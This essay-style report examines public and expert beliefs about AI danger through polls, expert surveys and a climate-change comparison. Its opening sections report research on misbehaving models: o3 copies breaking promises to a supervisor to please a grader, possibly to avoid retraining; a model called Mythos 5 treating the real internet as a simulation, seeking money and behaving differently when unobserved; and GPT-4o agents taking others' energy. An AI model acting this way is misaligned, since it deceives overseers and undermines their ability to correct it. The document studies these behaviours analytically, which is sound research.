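Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a milder version of the prediction on OpenAI's o3. They took copies of the model saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. One version learned that the grader, the automatic process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both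 versions then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late copy | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copy from late in training mostly did whatever it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the disagreement was trivial, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a disagreement between users and developers and did not mention the grader, the model's preferences changed little during training. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just more inclined to believe what it read.

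The result counts against the monk, at least for these copies of o3, but it doesn't show that they valued reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might please the grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining, and that their measure can't distinguish between these motives. The models also only chose the answer they expected to score well, which is a much smaller step than seizing control of the scoring, which Cohen and Hutter feared.

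### How traits spread in training

Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a general framework for such changes in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They call it trait selection decomposition, and it measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Several groups have borrowed mathematics from evolutionary biology for this purpose. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, for example, tests the Price equation on small language models. In its simplest form, where attempts multiply in proportion to their reward, the equation is

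change in a trait's average level = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward.

The covariance, Cov, is positive if attempts with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and that 80% of those attempts succeed, compared with 60% of the others. After one round, the share of attempts in which it thinks about the grader rises to about 12.9%. After eight rounds, the share is more than half, even though nobody directly rewarded the trait.

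Real training adjusts a model instead of copying its attempts, but something similar happens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers a common method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and scores Ā above average, then each batch of training strengthens it by an amount proportional to

π × Ā.

Beam's developers found that they could predict how behaviours would change more accurately by combining how common each one was before reinforcement learning with how much it helped to earn reward (its "advantage"). For example, a habit that appears in half of all attempts and has an advantage of 0.1 gains five times as much at first as one that appears in 1% of attempts and has an advantage of 1.

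Varied training helps to explain why general strategies spread. Suppose that training time is divided equally between several kinds of task. One strategy is a trick that has an advantage of 1 but works on only one kind of task. Another is to work out what the grader will check, which has an advantage of 0.1 on every kind. With two kinds of task, the trick's average advantage is 0.5, so it spreads faster. With a hundred, its average falls to 0.01, and the grader strategy spreads much faster. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework likewise predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across environments.

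The argument resembles instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for most goals, because pleasing the grader is useful in most training tasks. But pleasing the grader can spread as a strategy even if the model has no long-term goal and never reasons about what would be useful. What gains influence is a "cognitive pattern", the term *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses for a computation inside the AI that affects its actions. If seeking power never earns reward in training, this kind of selection gives it no advantage.

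What the scorer checks therefore matters a great deal. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. An agent that stops because the task would require breaking into somebody's computer gets no marks, and one that carries on gets full marks. This is selection by people, as in Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding, but these people are like breeders who don't check a dog's temperament.

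The evidence is mixed on whether such training caused Mythos 5's recklessness. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning that let the model treat the real internet as a simulation, and found examples during reinforcement learning. These didn't become more common as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single cause. Adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour made such reasoning rarer.

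### Three explanations for the same act

An agent that takes another's energy may do so because the scenario suggests it, because people in stories do it, or because it has worked out that energy would help it reach a goal. These can occur together, and training can strengthen any of them. They differ in what should make the behaviour stop:

| Why the agent does it | What should make it stop |
|---|---|
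| The scenario suggests it | Describing the same situation differently |
| It copies human writing | Training a similar model without such writing |
| It has reasoned that this is a means to its goal | Making the means useless, or offering an easier route to the goal |

GPT-4o's attacks appear to belong largely in the first row, since the word "game" changed neither the energy available nor the consequences of running out. The second row may also apply, but only a comparison between models with different training data could establish that. Mythos 5's search for money belongs mainly in the third row. The instructions suggested hacking but not buying a phone number, and each step makes sense only as a means to the next. A stricter test would be to re-run the model with a working email account from the start. If it still looked for money, the explanation would be wrong.

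Asking a model for its reasons isn't enough to establish what they are. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit that it might be doing harm when the question came as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using training to change what the model believed. If they had stated the grader's preferences in the prompt instead, the model might have recognised a test.

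*The Energy Society* (2026) simulates agents that recommend actions to one another. Each token an agent produces uses some of its energy, and an agent with none left stops operating. A similar experiment could test whether agents take energy because it is scarce or because it is useful. Researchers could give some agents barely enough energy to survive and others far more, and vary whether extra energy would help with an assigned task. If scarcity drives conflict, agents with plenty should not take energy from others. If agents take energy because it is useful, those with plenty should still take more, but only when it would help with the task.

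## What the public believes, and the reasons people give

Most Americans now say they worry that AI could threaten human survival. Polls give a fairly good idea of how many people worry but a much poorer idea of why, because pollsters have rarely asked how people think AI would threaten us. Someone who answers "very concerned" may be picturing a machine that needs our electricity, one that won't let anyone switch it off, or a general with a fleet of killer drones.

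### How many people worry

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, 38% of American adults said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Recent news coverage of warnings about rogue AI agents may have increased concern.

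Other pollsters found much the same that month. Politico surveyed more than 2,000 adults. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two thirds of them saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw a very small chance or none. The two thirds include the 17% of all Americans who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe us all out. That figure is hard to interpret, because you can be certain that something could happen and still think it won't. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

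Worry that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

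This split may be quite new. *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025 and found no link between their politics and their overall concern about AI. But a sample that small could have missed a gap like the one on Politico's question, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk.

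Liberals' views changed and conservatives' didn't, but the arguments about scarcity and power are the same for both groups. Something else must explain the difference, perhaps the companies and politicians that each side associates with AI. This is a reason to doubt that most people form their opinion by working through either argument.

### How the question changes the answer

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. Critics complained that earlier questions in the survey had primed people to worry. These included one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another that mentioned an open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity".

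YouGov then ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, on 7–11 April, and changed several things:

- It dropped the question about AI overtaking human intelligence and asked about the letter only afterwards.
- It began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause.
- It listed AI alongside eight other possible causes.
- It let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The 10% who did so skipped the question about concern.

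This time 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, so the total was 46% in both polls. The earlier questions evidently had not caused the concern.

The second poll also showed how loosely people use the word "concerned". Two thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and just as many about a world war doing so. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI, and a quarter of the sample was concerned about an alien invasion. But only 43% were concerned about the end of the human race in general. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end humanity ought to fear that humanity will end, so at least 23% of the sample gave inconsistent answers. People seem to worry more when a question names a cause.

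When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so at least as many people should be concerned about this as about AI. But the figure was lower than the 46% who had worried about AI three years earlier, even though a YouGov poll had found that worry about AI rose during 2025.

The kind of answer a question asks for matters much more than these details. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. The voters said whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and also chose the two political issues they cared about most. A third method is to let people write down threats in their own words. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation that used this method in Britain, cites earlier surveys in the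 United States and the Netherlands that did the same. The share of people who seem worried falls steeply as the question does less of the work for them:

| What people had to do | Who answered | Share who did |
|---|---|---|
| Say they were concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% |
| Say there was at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | US adults, September 2026 | About two thirds |
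| Say that human extinction because of AI was likely | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Mention AI without a prompt | Dutch respondents, by 2024 | About 11% |
| Mention AI without a prompt | US respondents, by 2024 | About 7% |
| Choose AI as one of their top two issues | US registered voters, May–June 2026 | 6% |

The unprompted answers are older than the rest, so more people might mention AI today. But the 27% and the 6% come from the same voters in the same week. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but didn't put it among their top two issues.

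These answers can be consistent. Most homeowners would say they were concerned about fire if asked, but few would list it among their worries, and fewer would base their vote on it. The difference between the answers does mean that many of the 73% have probably not thought about the subject for long. They may have no settled explanation of why AI would be dangerous until a pollster asks for one.

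In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them, so a lack of experience with AI doesn't fully explain the worry. Age may explain part of the difference, since adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those aged 65 and over.

### Fear of AI and fear of its owners

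Both the resource-competition account and the argument from power concern an AI that acts against people for reasons of its own. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans which concerned them more, however, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Respondents had to pick one, so some of the 52% will also fear autonomous AI, as the CBS poll suggests.

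In Travis M.'s study, participants rated sixteen concerns one at a time. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, all of which involve people misusing AI. Job loss came fourth and the concentration of power in a few hands fifth. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh, and that item described a gradual process, with examples such as software that chooses advertisements and videos. Differences in the middle of the ranking were small.

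People also use "power" differently from the theorems, where it means an agent's average ability to achieve goals. In a CBS News (2026) poll of US adults on 13–15 May, 78% said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power, 78% said to replace human workers, and 68% said to make tasks easier. Somebody who tells a pollster that AI is "all about power" may well mean the power of these companies. Most Americans told Quinnipiac they don't trust the companies' leaders.

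Jobs are the scarce resource that people most clearly expect to lose to AI. Semafor reports a poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly eight in ten US adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expected it to increase them. This expectation of competition is far more common than the belief that AI will probably end humanity. But as in the dispute over data centres, the competition is with companies rather than with AI itself. When a translator loses work to a language model, her employer has a use for the salary it no longer pays her, while the software has none.

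The job figures show that people expect to lose something scarce because of AI, but not that anyone concludes from this that AI will attack us. The figures therefore don't establish that the public accepts the resource-competition account.

### Reasons in people's own words

The best evidence on people's reasons comes from those who are not worried. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed and why. This time 31.2% disagreed, and researchers sorted their comments into themes. A comment could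 fall under more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
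| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Most of these people were not answering an argument about why AI would turn on us. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which prompted the reply that those are worse. Many who said "not yet" seemed to think nobody needs to worry about AI today if it can't destroy humanity today.

The less common answers reveal more about what people imagine. One person thought AI unlikely to have a reason to take over "because they don't experience actual emotion". That is a good objection to a story about hostile machines, but it doesn't apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which resists the engineer without feeling anything. Another person didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer, an objection that the argument from power addresses.

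No theme in the results is an objection about competition for resources, although an objection that only two people raised got its own heading. Someone who thought of the danger as a fight over resources might have replied that there is enough energy for everyone, or that a machine doesn't need food or land. One comment mentioned "resource wars", but as a more realistic threat than AI. This suggests that competition for resources is not what comes to mind when Americans hear about extinction from AI. The evidence is weak, because people who reject a conclusion may never have considered the reasons for it.

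The people who agreed with the statement also explained their answers, but Rethink Priorities did not formally analyse their comments. It reports that many simply repeated that AI was a risk. One wrote that AI had "a lot of risk potential".

No published study appears to have counted how many worried people reason from competition for resources. It is therefore unknown whether the resource-competition account is the usual popular explanation or just a memorable one that writers like to quote. Several surveys come close to the subject without settling it:

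- *Scary Robots*, an older survey of a representative British sample, tested how familiar people were with eight common stories about AI. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. This story describes an outcome and leaves open why the AI would use its power against anyone.
- Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, presented 960 Americans with everyday failures, such as a chatbot giving wrong answers to a trivia question. They started from a longer list of problems and left out "resource demands", because these rarely show up in a single conversation with a chatbot.
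- Travis M. gave people a ready-made list of concerns to rate. A rating shows how much a concern worries somebody, but not what they think would cause it.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include leading advocates and critics of AI. The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic. Twelve speakers gave a total of 14 chains of reasoning in which an AI with misaligned goals acquires resources and so comes to compete with humanity, roughly one chain for every eight pessimistic conclusions.

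In those chains the misaligned goal comes first and the competition comes last, as it does in Cohen's argument about the camera. Koçak and colleagues also found that, across all topics, the guests left at least one premise unstated for 76% of their conclusions. If people who talk about AI for a living skip steps this often, a one-line survey answer won't show which argument the respondent has in mind, and "It will need our resources" could be the whole argument or only its conclusion.

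A pollster could get round this by changing the scenario instead of asking for reasons. One group would say how worried they were about advanced AI. A second would do the same after imagining that AI had its own unlimited supply of energy and materials, and a third after imagining that people could always switch it off. If the second group worried much less than the first, scarcity would be an important part of the public's fear. If only the third group worried less, the main fear would be losing control.

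### The psychology of rivalry

Realistic conflict theory, from psychology, would explain why a story about resources might appeal to people. It holds that groups become hostile when they compete for something that only one of them can have. In its most famous test, in 1954, Muzafer Sherif and colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma, split them into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups were soon raiding each other's cabins. They became friendlier when the researchers gave them problems that neither group could solve alone, such as restoring the camp's water supply.

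If people think about AI as they think about a rival group, they may expect it to behave like the boys at the camp. They would then move easily from "it needs what we need" to "it will hate us", which might explain why popular accounts so often begin with a shortage and go on to describe AI as an enemy. People could reach that conclusion without making a mistake about machines, just by applying to them what is usually true of people.

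Experiments with robots partly fit the theory. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2017 study by Jakub Złotowski and colleagues in which people read about robots. Describing a robot as autonomous made people see a greater threat to human safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. It also made them more favourable to halting robotics research.

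Resources were thus only one of the things people felt they might lose. In realistic conflict theory, competition comes first and makes the other group seem threatening, but here the robots' autonomy came first and the perceived threat to resources followed. People may have reasoned that a machine that makes its own decisions might take things from us, which is closer to the argument from power than to one from scarcity. They may also have felt a general unease and expressed it on whatever scale the researchers offered.

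Pauketat and colleagues tried to separate the effects of autonomy and sentience, the capacity to feel, because stories about AI usually combine the two. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, they described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience had the larger effect on whether people credited the AI with a mind and thought it deserved moral consideration. Autonomy did more to make people see AI as a threat, and sentience affected perceived threat inconsistently.

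The public finds autonomous machines more alarming than feeling ones, which fits the argument from power, because that argument depends on an AI's goals and not on its feelings. People can react this way without having heard the argument. But describing an AI as autonomous had no effect on which policies people supported.

Perhaps the way writers talk about AI misleads the public. Critics have long complained that words such as "wants" and "decides" encourage people to imagine a human mind in the machine. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most of them read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and products. Half the versions used humanlike language and half avoided it. For example, some participants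 read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The participants answered questions before and after reading, including one about whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI. Hou and colleagues compared how well the results fitted two hypotheses, that the humanlike wording mattered and that it didn't. For the two technologies combined, the results for all but one question favoured the hypothesis that the wording didn't matter. The results were inconclusive for the question about whether AI would match human teachers.

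Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they were clearly more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and trusted safety testing less, so the experiment could detect a change of opinion. Even these articles had no clear effect on the belief that people might lose control of AI.

A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it calls a program "smart", at least straight after reading, so verbs alone are less likely to have led the public to expect a hostile rival. However, the humanlike texts in this experiment were neutral explanations of how the technology works. "The AI wants your atoms" is a threat as well as a figure of speech, and Hou and colleagues did not test humanlike and mechanical versions of a threat. They also point out that small effects could build up over years of reading.

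### What AI experts know and believe

Most AI experts don't know much about instrumental convergence, so it is too simple to contrast a public that fears competition with experts who reason from that idea. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. The abstract reports that 21% had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Among academics, 70% were in this last group.

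Yet 51% of the experts agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". Only 37% or so knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so some must have reached this view another way. They may have known the argument under a different name, extrapolated from how models already behave, or picked up the idea from films. The word "spontaneously" also fits the argument badly, because Omohundro's robot protects itself so that it can keep playing chess, and an expert who understood this could have disagreed with the statement.

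Field found that the experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control. Of those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29% expected future AI to be a mere tool without goals of its own, compared with 41% of the others. The difference was larger between those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) and those who didn't. Only 15% of those who knew it thought we could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of those who didn't.

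Comparing professions shows where the disagreement lies. These are average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | AI safety researchers | Other academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will develop drives towards self-preservation | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
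| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups hardly differ over whether AI will try to preserve itself, but they differ greatly over whether people could stop it. If this is right, many experts who dismiss the danger accept something like the first half of the argument from power and reject the second, much as Thorstad accepts that power is useful but doubts that AI will use it to disempower humanity. The figures for safety researchers are shaky, though, because they look as if they come from only seven people, and most of those in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

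Field suggests that experts may be sceptical because they don't know the research. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Thorstad has studied the power-seeking theorems in detail and remains one of their strongest critics.

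A much larger survey suggests that the typical AI researcher worries about the same things as the public. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers in June and July 2024 what one thing worried them most, and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 4% mentioned keeping AI under control or in line with human values, and only 3% named existential risk. One researcher wrote that they feared not a "gone-rogue AI" like Skynet, the computer in the Terminator films, but the people who use much stupider AI for their own benefit.

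When O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers' answers with a 2023 survey of the British public, both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed mainly about the benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

Each person could name only their greatest worry, so the 97% who didn't name extinction may still consider it possible. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Both surveys had low response rates, about 8% and 10%, and researchers with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Still, among experts, as among the public, the number who seem worried depends heavily on whether the question mentions catastrophe.

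## Does it matter if people are worried for different reasons?

Suppose a woman refuses to swim in a river because she thinks there are sharks in it. There are no sharks, but a factory upstream leaks poison into the water. If a friend convinces her that there are no sharks, he has refuted her argument, but the river is as dangerous as before. If sharks were her only reason to stay out, she will probably now swim in it.

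Showing that there will be plenty of energy for people and machines would answer those who fear AI only because energy is scarce, but it wouldn't answer the argument that AI will seek power. Likewise, Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems wouldn't comfort someone whose electricity bill has gone up because of a data centre.

How strong the remaining arguments need to be depends on what is at stake. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could wipe out humanity, Price suggests accepting no more risk than that of a commercial flight, roughly one serious accident per ten million flights.

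By this standard, a critic who refutes one argument for danger is a long way from showing that AI is safe enough. Price admits that his principle could rule out almost anything if people were free to imagine a big enough disaster. He replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny, but this reply is only as good as the reasoning behind those probabilities. The principle also doesn't tell anyone which precautions to take, so people who are worried for the wrong reason may take the wrong ones, as the woman by the river would if she bought a shark net.

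### What public agreement is worth

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This is not good evidence of danger, because films, headlines and dislike of technology companies could make most people worry even if AI posed no such threat. People sometimes worry without good cause: a quarter of one YouGov sample was concerned that an alien invasion might end humanity.

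Suppose that a worried majority is 90% likely if the danger is real and 80% likely if it isn't. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and then learns that most people are worried, should raise their estimate to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81,

or about 11%. The result depends mostly on how easily people would worry about nothing. These figures are only illustrations:

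| Chance of a worried majority if the danger is real | Chance of one if it isn't | A 10% estimate should rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 45% | 18% |
| 90% | 9% | 53% |

Asking more people helps only if they formed their opinions separately. Suppose ten groups have never influenced one another, and each is 90% likely to worry if the danger is real and 80% likely to if it isn't. If all ten were worried, the estimated chance that the danger is real should rise from 10% to about 27%. But people who have seen the same films and read the same headlines are more like one group than ten.

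Experts' opinions should be better evidence, because experts are less likely to worry about something they can see is harmless. Field cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a probability of more than 10%. But experts can also believe things for bad reasons, such as thinking a theorem proves more than it does. Turner and colleagues explicitly said they had not proved that AI will seek power, so it is a mistake to say that mathematicians have proved it. An expert's mistake may last longer than a popular one, because many people can see that "it will need our electricity" leaves something out, but few can check a proof.

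Experts also tend to explain their predictions more fully than their reasons. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, the guests stated 95% of their forecasts outright but only about two-thirds of their causal claims. Yet much of their disagreement is about causes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the risks as AI develops, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Koçak and colleagues find that both men consider human extinction unacceptable. The two men disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. A listener who remembers only how worried each man is won't know which future events should change the listener's own mind.

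### The ozone hole and the greenhouse effect

Climate change is a precedent, because many people were right that the planet was warming but wrong about why. For *What Do People Know About Global Climate-Change* (1994), Ann Bostrom (not the philosopher) and colleagues interviewed members of the public about global warming. People generally thought that warming was bad and very likely, and many believed it had already begun. But they tended to confuse it with the loss of the ozone layer, and they often blamed spray cans or pollution in general. Many expected more skin cancer, which is an effect of ozone loss. Some took the word "greenhouse" literally and expected the climate to become hot and steamy.

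Education didn't prevent the confusion. In a companion study, *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) gave a questionnaire to two well-educated groups and found that they poorly understood the main cause, carbon dioxide. Sixteen years later, a national study by Yale researchers, described in *Large gaps found in public understanding of climate change* (2010), found that 63% of Americans believed that global warming was happening, but only 45% understood that carbon dioxide traps heat. Large majorities still blamed spray cans and the hole in the ozone layer. Skeptical Science reports that 73% thought the hole contributed at least a little. Fleming, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Indiscriminate, Irrelevant, and Sometimes Wrong*, describe such misconceptions as widespread and persistent.

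People who were wrong about the cause of global warming were often wrong about the remedy too. Ann Bostrom's interviewees mostly wanted to control pollution in general, and few of their proposals involved carbon dioxide or energy use. According to NewEnergyNews (2010), some people in the Yale study thought preventing new holes in the ozone layer would be a workable solution.

Other research suggests that explaining a remedy builds more support for it than describing the danger. In *Fighting Climate Change*, a study of 40,000 people in 20 countries, educational videos that explained how climate policies work increased support for them, but videos that only described the effects of climate change did not. But explanation may not be enough if a remedy is unpleasant. In *Efficacy Trade-Offs in Individuals’ Support for Climate Change Policies*, Rosentrater, Sælensminde and colleagues (2012) found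 that people intended to vote for policies that were good for the environment in general and caused them no hardship, even though these policies had at best an indirect effect on the climate.

Building more power stations might reassure people who fear an electricity shortage without making an AI any more willing to accept correction. Warnings that only made people more afraid would not solve this problem.

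The comparison with climate change has two weaknesses. First, climate scientists had strong evidence about what causes warming, so they could tell which public beliefs were mistaken. Researchers still disagree about whether AI would seek power, so nobody can judge public beliefs about it in the same way. Second, a mistaken reason can lead to a useful remedy. CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, are also powerful greenhouse gases, so phasing them out to protect the ozone layer slowed global warming too. Similarly, neighbours who block a data centre to protect their water supply may unintentionally delay the training of a dangerous system.

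### Should experts tell a simpler story?

People who misunderstood the cause of global warming still trusted climate scientists. Resilience's *Americans’ knowledge of climate change* reports that participants in the Yale study trusted scientists far more than any other source of information on the subject. The study came less than a year after the Climategate scandal, in which emails between prominent climate scientists became public just before an international summit. In one, a scientist mentioned using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline".

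Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, writes that the emails contained nothing like fraud, and that most of the controversy came from people with a misleading picture of how good science works. Such misunderstandings are not surprising. According to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Americans generally think well of science but know little about how scientists work, and usually cannot name a living scientist.

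The philosopher Stephen John drew a provocative conclusion from the affair. John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. On his account, people who learn from scientists rely on two premises:

- *The epistemological premise:* if a claim meets scientific standards, I should accept it.
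- *The sociological premise:* scientific institutions work well enough that, when scientists make a claim, the best explanation is that it meets those standards.

Climate sceptics usually accept the first premise and deny the second. John thinks that openness can lead people to reject true claims, because many judge scientists by a mistaken idea of science. Experts may therefore sometimes do better to "well-lead" an audience, guiding people to true beliefs by glossing over complications or sounding more precise than the evidence allows. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) recounts his example of a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking. The villagers are wrong about the number of wolves, but they rightly believe that the sheep are in danger, and they come to help.

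A researcher might defend the story about AI and scarce energy in the same way, because it is short and easy to picture. If it persuades people to take a real danger seriously, perhaps the missing steps don't matter. But the shepherd's lie works only because villagers would respond to one wolf much as they would to a pack. If he had shouted that the barn was on fire, they would have brought buckets, which are little use against a wolf.

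Moore raises two practical objections to well-leading. It fails if the audience finds out about it, and it works only on people who already trust the speaker. He quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says his colleagues argue freely about trade agreements in seminars but hide their doubts in public, for fear of giving "ammunition to the barbarians". A suspicious audience will look for such doubts and, when it finds them, become more suspicious. John himself accepts that the strategy can backfire.

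Figdor adds that scientists compete for attention with companies, campaigners and television channels, so John's two premises are not enough. People must also be willing to put scientists ahead of these rivals. She argues that openness can help to win back respect that scientists once took for granted. She also points out that John is inconsistent, because he condemns "wishful speaking", in which experts make poorly established claims for some practical purpose, on the grounds that it treats people's beliefs as something to manipulate, and the shepherd's lie does this too. Kelsall's *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* also rejects John's position.

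The objections are strongest against deliberate falsehood, but popular accounts of AI danger usually err by leaving things out. When Cohen told reporters that finite resources made competition unavoidable, he was giving the last step of an argument he believed. Nobody can explain six assumptions in one sentence, and a short version does little harm if listeners can find the full argument and it supports the same conclusion.

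Most people won't look for the long version, but someone they trust might. Moore calls such people and groups "trust proxies". During the AIDS epidemic, many people relied on the activist group ACT UP, which learned enough medicine to challenge how researchers ran clinical trials. A journalist or politician who looks into AI danger plays a similar part. They might object to a researcher that space contains far more energy than the Earth. A good answer may leave them more convinced, but if the researcher had relied on scarcity alone, they would tell people that the experts hadn't thought of space.

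A simple story can also mislead by drawing attention to whichever danger is easiest to describe. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the vivid stories in books about superintelligence, but said that being simple to tell "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

### Which messages move people

Campaigners have begun to test what persuades the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the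 most compelling and which the least.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

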